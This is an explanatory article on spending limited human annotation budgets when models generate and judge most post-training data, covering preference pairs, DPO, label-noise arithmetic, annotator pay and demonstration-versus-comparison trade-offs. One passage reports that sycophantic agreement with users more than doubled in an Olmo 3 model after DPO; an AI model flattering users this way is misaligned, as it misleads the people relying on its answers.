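# How to spend limited human annotation when models generate and label most of the training data

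## Where human judgement enters a pipeline run mostly by models

Post-training turns a language model, which at first can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. It uses examples of good answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. People once supplied nearly all of both, but other models now write most of the answers and make most of the comparisons. People supply the small, expensive remainder.

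A human label is a judgement that a person is responsible for, even if they used tools to reach it. A model label is a judgement that a model produced and nobody reviewed. Both kinds often go into the same training run, and the standard training formulas treat them alike, so developers have to decide beforehand how much to trust each. The best way to spend the annotation budget, which is the money or time available for labels, depends first on where in the process a person can still change the outcome.

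### One prompt on its way through

A prompt such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" might come from a log of real conversations, a hired writer, or a model that produces new prompts from a few seed examples. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names prompt writing and very hard tasks as the main things developers buy from people apart from comparisons. The prompts determine which topics the model practises, so a collection without medical questions will teach little medical caution, however good its labels are.

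Most pipelines then start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A pharmacist could write the ideal answer to the ibuprofen question, but usually nobody asks one to. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

After SFT, the model answers each prompt several times, using random sampling so that the answers differ. For the Japanese model LLM-jp-4, developers drew four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Developers prefer responses from the model in training, or a closely related one, because each model family has its own patterns and mistakes. A person can correct responses at this stage. If the pharmacist fixes one sentence of a response, the original and corrected versions form a pair.

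A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks the better one. It became the usual unit of feedback because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. A human annotator typically sees the responses side by side and picks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training often uses only which response was preferred and ignores by how much. Because the label is relative, the preferred response may still be incorrect.

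A judge model, which is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses, does the same work. The judge prompt in *RM-OPD* (2026) is typical. It contains the conversation and two responses marked A and B, and it instructs the judge to reason briefly about whichever criteria matter most for the question and to choose A or B, with no ties allowed. People influence these labels indirectly, by writing the judge's instructions. The LLM-jp team wrote one judge prompt for helpfulness and another for safety. In both, the team told the judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, not to penalise differences in the length of a response's reasoning, a single instruction that can shift labels across the whole data set.

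The next step is filtering. The LLM-jp team kept pairs with large gaps between the judge's scores, and for safety prompts it required the best response to score above 3 and to lead by at least 1 point. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) began with 60,850 prompts and ended with 12,204 pairs for the smaller of its two models, about one pair for every five prompts. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had the judge evaluate each of 382 pairs twice, kept the 307 with matching verdicts as preference pairs, and dropped the other 75. A project with money for annotators could have sent them those 75, since contradictory verdicts are a fairly clear sign that the judge is unreliable on those pairs. Passing such cases from a model to a person is called deferral.

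### How a pair changes the model

Developers can train on the surviving pairs in two main ways. The older one goes through a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give any single response a score. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives a careful answer about ibuprofen a reward of 2 and a breezy one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the careful answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

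Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual label. Lambert derives this formula in full. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picks the careful answer, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picks the breezy one. The size of the gradient on the gap between the two rewards is one minus the predicted probability of the label, which is 0.27 for the careful answer and 0.73 for the breezy one. The surprising label therefore moves the reward model nearly three times as far as the expected one here, whether the mistake was the reward model's or the annotator's.

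Once trained, the reward model scores new responses during reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make high-scoring responses more likely. A few thousand comparisons can thus steer the model on prompts that no annotator saw. Some developers have replaced the single score with a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to game. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia had such a model compare every possible pair of responses to each prompt. Sixteen responses would make 120 pairs, so even at a dollar per comparison, human annotators would cost $120 for one prompt at one step of training.

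Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It puts the following quantity in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

r(A) = β × log(π(A) / π₀(A))

π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to response A, π₀(A) is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model keeps to that copy. Before the first update every such reward is zero and the predicted preference is 0.50. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the rewards differ by 0.14 and the predicted preference rises to 0.53. DPO can be light work. The *Grounding Language Models in Speech* experiment, on a very small model, ran its first round on 89 pairs in 4.5 minutes of computing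 time on a graphics processor.

Evaluation is the last point where people can intervene. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained model with its starting point in blind tests. A majority vote of four judge models gave the trained model 63% wins, 23% ties and 13% losses. A majority vote of human annotators gave it 51% wins and 9% losses, leaving about 41% ties. Both votes favored the trained model, but the human vote produced many more ties. The annotators were not experts and the test was small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

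A disagreement about quality can be impossible to settle without human labels. The CantoneseLLM team assumed that a more detailed system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's question, would produce better responses. But the judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, favoured the responses from the plain prompt in 54% of cases and those from the detailed one in 20%. The team may have been wrong about its prompt, or the judge may favour shorter answers. A few hundred comparisons by Cantonese speakers would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the team lacked the resources to collect any human preference labels.

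### From mostly human labels to mostly model labels

In early reinforcement learning from human feedback, people wrote the example answers and compared the responses. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages. Anthropic had introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare responses. Lambert, in his book and in *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, dates the shift to model labelling to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, because earlier models were too unreliable to supervise data. UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference data set labelled by a model, followed in 2023 and did much to popularise DPO. Some recipes have since dropped the comparison altogether. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, starts from the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than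 the quality of either. Its developers therefore paired a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, and labelled the strong model's response as better without comparing the two.

People still label data, but one round of their annotation can now help train several models. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, including 10,000 from the human-annotated set HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. Nvidia later also used HelpSteer3 to train the generative reward models behind Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders do not know what mix of human and model labels they use.

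His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but strongly biased. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example of such a bias. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with whatever the user believes, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs that set a strong model's response against a weak one's. Training on these alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. More pairs from the same recipe would presumably have repeated the problem, so somebody has to look at the results from outside the recipe to notice it.

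### What human judgement costs

Human annotation is expensive. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, an AITraining.jobs listing updated hourly from the public job boards of companies that recruit annotators, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. The typical range was $35 to $150. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* showed a median of $60 for coding work. These advertised rates may differ from what workers take home, and the site earns commission on some referrals.

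Expertise raises the price, but the choice of platform matters about as much. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platform medians for 7 November to 4 December 2026:

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
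| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Advertised pay varies partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

Many annotators earn far less than these medians. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union, found a median wage of $15 an hour among the 160 US data workers it surveyed. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks.

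Demand at the upper end is large enough to support whole companies. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of more than $133 each. Mercor seeks postgraduate study or a degree from a prestigious institution plus two or three years of experience even for *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing at $50 to $60 an hour that requires no particular specialism. Lambert notes that buyers also have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

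An hourly rate is still some way from the price of a label that a developer can use. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches while the instructions settle. Some tasks also take far longer than a comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer on a Mercor project who composed prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours and then went on to other workers for review. A simple formula brings these costs together:

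cost per usable label = (hourly price × hours per label + cost of review) / share of labels kept

Suppose one annotator costs $20 an hour and another $50, both take six minutes per comparison, and each comparison costs another $1 to review. If the buyer can keep 40% of the first annotator's labels and 90% of the second's, a usable label costs $7.50 from the first and $6.67 from the second. These numbers are invented, but the union's survey suggests why buyers who economise might be able to keep a smaller share of labels. More than half of the workers with a set time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

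### What a fixed budget forces a developer to decide

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 in 2026, and a model label less than one cent. A budget of $100,000 therefore buys 10,000 human labels at $10 each, or more than ten million model labels. Almost any developer with a choice would buy some of both, and so has to decide which work to give to people.

The developer must first decide what to ask annotators to do. In the time a pharmacist takes to write one full answer about ibuprofen, they could compare several pairs of answers, correct a few sentences, or write a rule for the judge model, such as requiring a good answer to include a question about which tablets the user takes. The developer must also decide which examples to show. These can be a random sample, cases where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, or examples picked by an active learning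 method, which uses the current model's state to select what to label next. Then the developer must choose whom to ask, a generalist at $50 an hour or a clinician at $180, and whether one opinion per example is enough.

The last decision is how to use the answers, though it should be made first because it limits the others. The answers can train the model directly, train a reward model that scores everything else, expose a fault in the judge's instructions, or be kept out of training to check the model labels. Measuring the judge's error rate requires examples drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities, since a sample of only hard cases would overstate that rate. For training, a random sample may use most of the clinician's paid hours on pairs that the judge already labels correctly.

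## How much a cheap label is worth against a good one

At Lambert's prices, one $10 human label costs as much as at least a thousand model labels. Which is the better purchase depends on how often the model labels are wrong and whether their errors cancel out. The price per label also excludes much of what a developer pays for a finished dataset.

### The full cost of a dataset

A developer who collects preference pairs pays for human labels, for model labels and for the responses to compare. If labelling happens in rounds, the developer also pays to retrain the model after each round and loses time while annotators work:

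total cost = human labels × price + model labels × price + responses × price + rounds × (cost of retraining + cost of waiting)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which studies annotators who work with an AI assistant, divides the price of a human label into a fixed payment per item, a bonus for correctly labeling test items on which the assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer, and the cost of preparing those test items. The buyer learns nothing new from the test items, so if one item in ten is a test, each useful label costs about 11% more.

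Model labels take computing time. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a small classifier on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label 50,000 more. Training the classifier took under a minute, but the labelling added about 70% to the preference training time. They suggest that labelling each pair during training could avoid nearly all of this extra time.

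Generating responses can cost more than it first appears to. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) send some pairs to an oracle, a source the study treats as always correct, and let the model in training label the rest. On mathematics problems, each round used 300 oracle labels and 13,400 responses (eight for each of 1,675 prompts), or about 45 responses per oracle label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends generating many candidates per comparison when human labels are the bottleneck, and few when a judge model can label cheaply. Someone still has to find the best candidate. The paper puts this at three comparisons for eight candidates, but a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons over three rounds.

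Waiting for labels matters most in active learning, because the model has to learn from one batch before it can choose the next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs in batches of 50, since labelling delays often rule out choosing them one at a time. The table compares the cost of four rounds the size of CoAct's with the cost of a single large round, using quantities from CoAct and invented prices.

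| Cost | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 human labels at $5 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 53,600 responses at $0.002 | $107 | $107 |
| Retraining at $100 a round | $100 | $400 |
| Waiting at $1,000 a round | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $7,207 | $10,507 |

The extra $3,300 would buy 660 more labels. Choosing examples to label over four rounds is therefore worth the extra money only if the resulting 1,200 labels train the model at least as well as 1,860 labels bought all at once.

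### What a randomly wrong label is worth

Suppose a cheap label is the same as a clean one except that it is wrong at random with probability e. Write a label as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. Random errors multiply the average label by (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, because each wrong label cancels a right one. With 20% errors, the average falls to 0.6 of its original size. If preferences were close to even, the spread around the average barely changes, and the number of labels needed to detect an average grows with the inverse square of its size. A cheap label is therefore worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one.

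| Error rate | Worth, in clean labels | Number that match one clean label | Break-even price if a clean label costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2 | $4.05 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 | $3.20 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 | $1.80 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 | $0.80 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 | $0.20 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 | $0.05 |

The factor is a classical one in the theory of noisy labels, and Xu, Parmar and colleagues carry it over to DPO. If a developer has N clean labels and M model labels with random error rate e, the effective number of clean labels is:

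N_eff = N + M × (1 − 2e)²

With 1,000 clean labels and 20,000 model labels at 20% error, this gives an N_eff of 1,000 + 20,000 × 0.36, or 8,200. At 45% error, it gives 1,000 + 20,000 × 0.01, or 1,200. The theorem's upper limit on the gap between the trained model's expected reward and that of the best possible model is inversely proportional to the square root of N_eff. Adding the 20,000 model labels therefore divides the limit by √8.2, or about 2.9, at 20% error, but only by √1.2, or about 1.1, at 45%.

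These figures are optimistic because the proof shows that a noisy label is worth *at most* (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, but then uses that maximum as the actual worth. A noisy label reaches the maximum only on pairs where preferences are nearly even. On a pair where the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the better response is 0.9, a label with 20% error is worth 0.17 of a clean one by the proof's formula, not 0.36. If all pairs were this clear, the 20,000 model labels would count as about 3,400 clean ones instead of 7,200.

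The calculation also assumes that training gives noisy labels less weight, whereas standard DPO weights all pairs equally. In the simplest case, where every label bears on the same question, equal weights reduce the 8,200 only slightly, to about 8,000, but reduce the 1,200 to about 430. In that second case, the developer would do better to discard all 20,000 nearly random labels, because they would swamp the clean ones.

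Other work supports the general shape of the rule. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that DPO and related methods can stay accurate under random flips if the error rate e is far enough from 50%. The required distance shrinks as the dataset grows, but the number of labels times (1 − 2e)² must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 comparisons in which random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed the same kind of curve as with noiseless labels, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

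To use the rule, a developer needs an error rate. In the CoAct experiments, between 6% and 22% of the models' labels for their own responses differed from those of the oracle, GPT-5 with access to reference answers. At those rates, each label would be worth between 0.31 and 0.79 of a clean one. The rates measure disagreement between models, though, and might be different if the labels were compared with human ones.

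Taken literally, the rule leads to strange results. If a human label costs $10 and a model label one cent, model labels are the better value until their error rate reaches 48%. The rule also makes mixing the two pointless, because a dollar spent on a given kind always buys the same number of effective labels, however many the developer already has. Under the rule, the whole budget should go to whichever kind costs less per effective label.

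### Splitting one budget between weak and clean labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that the best mix of cheap and good labels changes with the budget. They used questions with two possible labels, adapted from public reading and common-sense tests. The student model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on "weak" labels from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on clean labels. The clean labels were answers already stored in the datasets rather than new annotations. Both prices were notional, at ten cents for each weak label and $1 for each clean one. Examples set aside to decide when to stop training also counted towards the budget.

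The study distinguishes three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, so the whole budget is best spent on weak ones. In the mixed regime, weak labels can bring the student close to the best performance they can produce, and some of the money should go to clean labels. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can buy enough clean labels to train the student almost fully, and weak ones add nothing.

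| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 1.0 | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 1.0 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 0.9 | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 87% | 88% | 87% |

The results are averages over three datasets, and guessing would score 50%. The shares are for the basic method in the third column and refer to the number of labels, not money. At $257, there are nine weak labels for every clean one, but each type takes about half the money. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money goes to weak labels. The accuracy gained per dollar also falls steeply as the budget grows. The last fourfold increase, about $3,000, raised accuracy by 5 percentage points.

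After the weak stage, Mallen and Belrose tried uncertainty sampling, a simple form of active learning, by buying clean labels for the examples on which the student's predictions were closest to 50/50. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. The gain may be chance, because each setting had only three training runs, with a spread of one to two points between them. The method also forces training to stop until the new labels arrive. Putting two weakly labelled examples into each prompt avoided that pause and gained 5 points at $65, probably because it made the task clear to the student.

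The price of weak labels mattered a lot at small budgets. When Mallen and Belrose raised it to 50 cents, the best accuracy of the basic method at $257 dropped from 77% to 63%. At $4,097, clean labels alone were best, even when weak labels cost one cent in a variant of the method that rewards confident predictions.

Larger students needed fewer clean labels. Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with weak labels from an older OpenAI model that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 clean labels reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same amounts brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's training service accepted, so weak labels never helped it. The service trained it somewhat differently from the Llama models, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results suggest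 that with today's much stronger models, clean labels may overtake weak ones early for knowledge the model already has.

The budgets appear to omit the true labels used to train the small model. It trained on 8,000 for each task, or as many as the dataset had, before it labelled anything. At $1 each, 8,000 labels would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. A developer whose judge model works from a written prompt avoids this cost, but one who has to train a labeller should include it in the budget.

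The experiment's results on MMLU were far from what the rule predicts. The weak labels were wrong 29.8% of the time, so each should be worth 0.16 of a clean label. At a tenth of the price, $1 of weak labels should match $1.60 of clean ones. Under the rule, then, the entire budget should go to weak labels at every size, but GPT-4o-mini did best with none.

### Why a model's errors do not average out

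The rule assumes that label errors are random, so a student model finds no pattern in them and gradually learns the right answers as it sees more labels. But a model's errors usually follow a pattern. A judge model that tends to prefer longer answers will do so whether the question is about ibuprofen or tax. The student can learn that preference as easily as it learns good medical advice, and more labels from the same judge teach it the preference more precisely.

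Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, put both kinds of error into one formula:

error = α / (N + λM)^β + δ / (1 + γN)^ρ + ε

N is again the number of clean labels and M the number of model labels. The first term is the error from having too little data, and both kinds of label reduce it. The exchange rate λ behaves much like (1 − 2e)² when errors are random. The second term is the error that the student copies from the labeller, and only clean labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is the error that no amount of data removes. The remaining symbols are constants to fit.

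Xu, James and Ryu tested this on medical images with expert labels from public datasets. On microscope images of lymph nodes, a general biomedical model labelled tissue as cancerous or not, and 27.2% of its labels were wrong. They then made a second set of labels with the same error rate by flipping true labels at random. The scores below are AUC, the chance that the student ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

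| Clean labels | Clean labels only | Plus 50,000 model labels | Plus 50,000 randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | 0.946 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.958 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 | not tested |

The model's labels helped greatly when there were ten clean labels, but did harm from 100 clean labels onwards. Students of very different sizes all levelled off between 0.841 and 0.865, close to the labelling model's own score of about 0.84, so using a larger student did not solve the problem.

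Under the rule, 50,000 labels with 27.2% errors should count as about 10,400 clean ones. When each set was combined with 100 clean labels, the randomly flipped labels matched only between 1,000 and 5,000 clean ones, and the model's labels did worse than 100 clean labels alone. Both sets had the same error rate, so the difference came from the pattern of the errors.

Part of the harm comes from how the students were trained. Xu, James and Ryu pooled all the labels and gave each the same weight, so 50,000 model labels outweighed 5,000 clean ones by ten to one. Mallen and Belrose finished training on clean labels alone, which may correct mistakes the student learned from the labeller. *Good Enough?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that outline structures in medical scans. Rough labels did little damage in early training because later training on good labels made up for them, but models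 used without that later training needed good labels from the start.

Text classifiers show similar effects. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted the labels of 2,818 short messages used to train a model that sorts support requests. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one, such as "password" for "login", lowered it by 7.4 points. On their curve for clean data, the full set was worth about 1,100 clean rows with the random errors and about 540 with the confusable ones, so each noisy row was worth roughly 0.4 or 0.2 of a clean row. The figure for random errors is close to the rule's 0.36, although the rule is for two options and these tasks had up to twelve. A language model also wrote the "clean" labels,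 and each noisy condition had only one training run.

Real labelling errors pass into the student in much the same way. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a student to find names in text using a language model's labels, then compared the two models' mistakes. About 79% of the names the student missed, 81% of those it marked only in part, and 55% of those it gave the wrong type were in places where the language model had also gone wrong. Some of this overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), a classifier for shop products reached 96% accuracy when trained on true labels but 66% when trained on labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. On two other datasets, the labeller and the classifier both did poorly on the rarer categories.

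Systematic errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, students trained on a model's labels beat those trained on randomly flipped labels by 0.03 to 0.04 AUC. The labeling model could only tell abnormal images from normal ones, but an abnormal image is some evidence for most diseases. Random flips at 28% were severely harmful for rare findings. Hernia appears in 0.2% of the images, so flipping 28% of the labels creates nearly 200 false hernia labels for every true one that survives. The (1 − 2e)² rule assumes two roughly balanced options, as in a preference pair, so developers should not apply it to rare events.

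The rule's estimate also matched the results of an experiment on preference data. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a classifier on 500 pairs, and it agreed with the original human labels 57–62% of the time. Under the rule, its 50,000 labels should be worth about 1,000 to 2,900 original labels. In their DPO experiments, training on those labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The match may be partly luck, because the original labels are noisy (human annotators agree only about 63% of the time on this dataset) and a judge model decided most of the comparisons between the trained models.

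The number of clean labels at which model labels stop helping varies widely. Xu, James and Ryu put it at 20 to 50 for skin images, about 100 for lymph nodes and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. For individual chest findings, it ranged from 50 to more than 5,000. For text, where the cheap labels came from hand-written rules, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) found it was below 200 on four of six older benchmarks. It was above 1,000 on two newer ones, and on a third the cheap labels still helped when all the available clean labels were used. Most of the newer tasks had many more categories, and a student model needs clean examples of each.

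A developer can test whether a labeller's labels are worth adding. Xu, James and Ryu train a student on the clean labels alone, then compare it with the labeller on the same held-out clean examples. They add the labeller's labels only if it scores higher than the student. This rule was right in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant. They suggest that 10 to 50 held-out labels are enough, but with 50, an accuracy near 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. If the two scores are closer than that, the developer needs more held-out labels to tell which is better.

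## What to ask people for: examples, comparisons, corrections or written rules

An expert can spend an hour writing answers, comparing or scoring them, correcting a model's draft, or writing rules for a judge model. The best choice depends on how long each task takes, what a model can learn from it, and how it tends to go wrong.

### What each form takes and teaches

A written answer, or demonstration, shows the model every aspect of the answer at once, from the facts to the format. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates that a demonstration may contain thousands of bits of information, while a comparison contains less than one. But comparisons are quicker. Annotators took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of a book, then 4 minutes to summarise it or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. When they made three comparisons per passage, they only had to read it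 once, so each comparison took 2.3 minutes including reading, compared with 6.5 for a written summary.

Comparisons can also rank two mediocre answers, which a demonstration can't do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less doubt about what a person values than demonstrations or corrections do, if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Part of that advantage comes from comparing behaviour across different starting points, which preference pairs don't do because both responses answer the same prompt. The proof also assumes complete sets of each kind of feedback, so it doesn't establish which kind is most informative per hour of annotation.

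Scores are the easiest form of feedback for a reward model to use because it can learn to predict them directly, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) points out. But one pharmacist's 7 may be another's 5, whereas a comparison relies on only one person's standard at a time.

Corrections start from the model's own attempt, and the tool used to make them matters a great deal. In *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators worked on 21 image descriptions in three ways: editing a draft by hand, ranking four drafts, and correcting a draft from the first wrong token (a word or part of one). For the last method, the annotator picks a replacement from the model's suggestions or types one, and the model rewrites everything after it. Coloured shading under unlikely tokens helped annotators find the errors.

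The table lists these times alongside those from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), in which annotators compared long answers and sometimes marked the passages they liked or disliked. Times can be compared only within the same task, and the image-description times are medians.

| Task | Form of input | Minutes per item | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | Written summary | 6.5 | One example to imitate |
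| Book passages | Comparison, three per passage | 2.3 | One pair |
| Long answers | Comparison | 7.0 | One pair |
| Long answers | Comparison with marked passages | 7.6 | About ten pairs |
| Image descriptions | Ranking of four drafts | 5.6 | Six pairs, and an acceptable answer for 52% of prompts |
| Image descriptions | Editing by hand | 11.4 | About one pair and an acceptable answer |
| Image descriptions | Correcting from the first wrong token | 5.5 | About seven pairs and an acceptable answer |

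Marking passages takes 9% longer and gives ten times as many pairs. But those ten pairs are less useful than ten separate comparisons, because they all come from the same two answers and a model wrote the improved version of each disliked passage.

The image experiment shows the weaknesses of ranking and editing by hand. Ranking doesn't help when all four drafts are bad, which happened on 10 of the 21 prompts. It was also barely faster than editing, averaging 684 seconds against 711, because a few hard prompts took very long to rank. Editing by hand always produces an acceptable answer, but the result reads less like the model's own writing. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, was 36% above normal, against 1% for token-by-token correction. The experiment was very small, and Yang and colleagues built the tool that performed best.

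### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Most pipelines use demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for the preference stage that follows. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Training used 100 to 20,000 examples, with DPO for the preference stage. The summarisation and helpfulness data included human writing or judgements, while models produced the data for the other two tasks.

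With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best share of demonstrations fell, often to about 25%. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Dropping demonstrations altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often replied to a problem with a bare answer, and DPO alone did not teach it to set out its working in the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest this is because DPO pulls the model towards a frozen copy of its starting state, and a worked solution is very unlike what that copy would write. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and raised performance on school mathematics by 15–20%.

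These shares are percentages of the examples, not of the money spent. If a demonstration costs $15 and a comparison $5, roughly the ratio of the times for book passages, then 250 demonstrations cost $3,750, the same as 750 comparisons, so a 25% share of the examples takes half the money. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the analysis with demonstrations costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as comparisons. At most prices, it was still worth buying some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. Favoring demonstrations more heavily made sense only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

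The experiment didn't test a popular arrangement in which a model writes the demonstrations and people supply only the comparisons. For each task, the demonstrations and comparisons were either both human or both synthetic. If Lambert is right that strong models now write better answers than most people, this arrangement would be the natural way to save money.

### Human examples against synthetic ones

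Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how far synthetic examples could replace human ones on eight datasets, four for checking a claim against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate synthetic examples from the same texts, then trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of a fixed size. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% sharply lowered performance. In sets of 5,000, including as few as 125 human examples reliably improved performance over using none.

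They then added 200 human examples to synthetic sets of various sizes and estimated how many more synthetic examples would have had the same effect. Dividing that number by 200 gives how many synthetic examples one human example is worth on average. A human example is the better buy if it costs less than that many synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price of a human example, in synthetic examples |
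|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia topics) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions on children's stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

Ashok and May give a ratio of 73 for WANLI but state it backwards, as if synthetic examples cost more than human ones. The estimates come from fitted curves, and they warn against taking the largest literally. FEVER's ratio is low because accuracy had already levelled off. GPT-3 drafted WANLI's "human" examples, and people then revised and labelled them.

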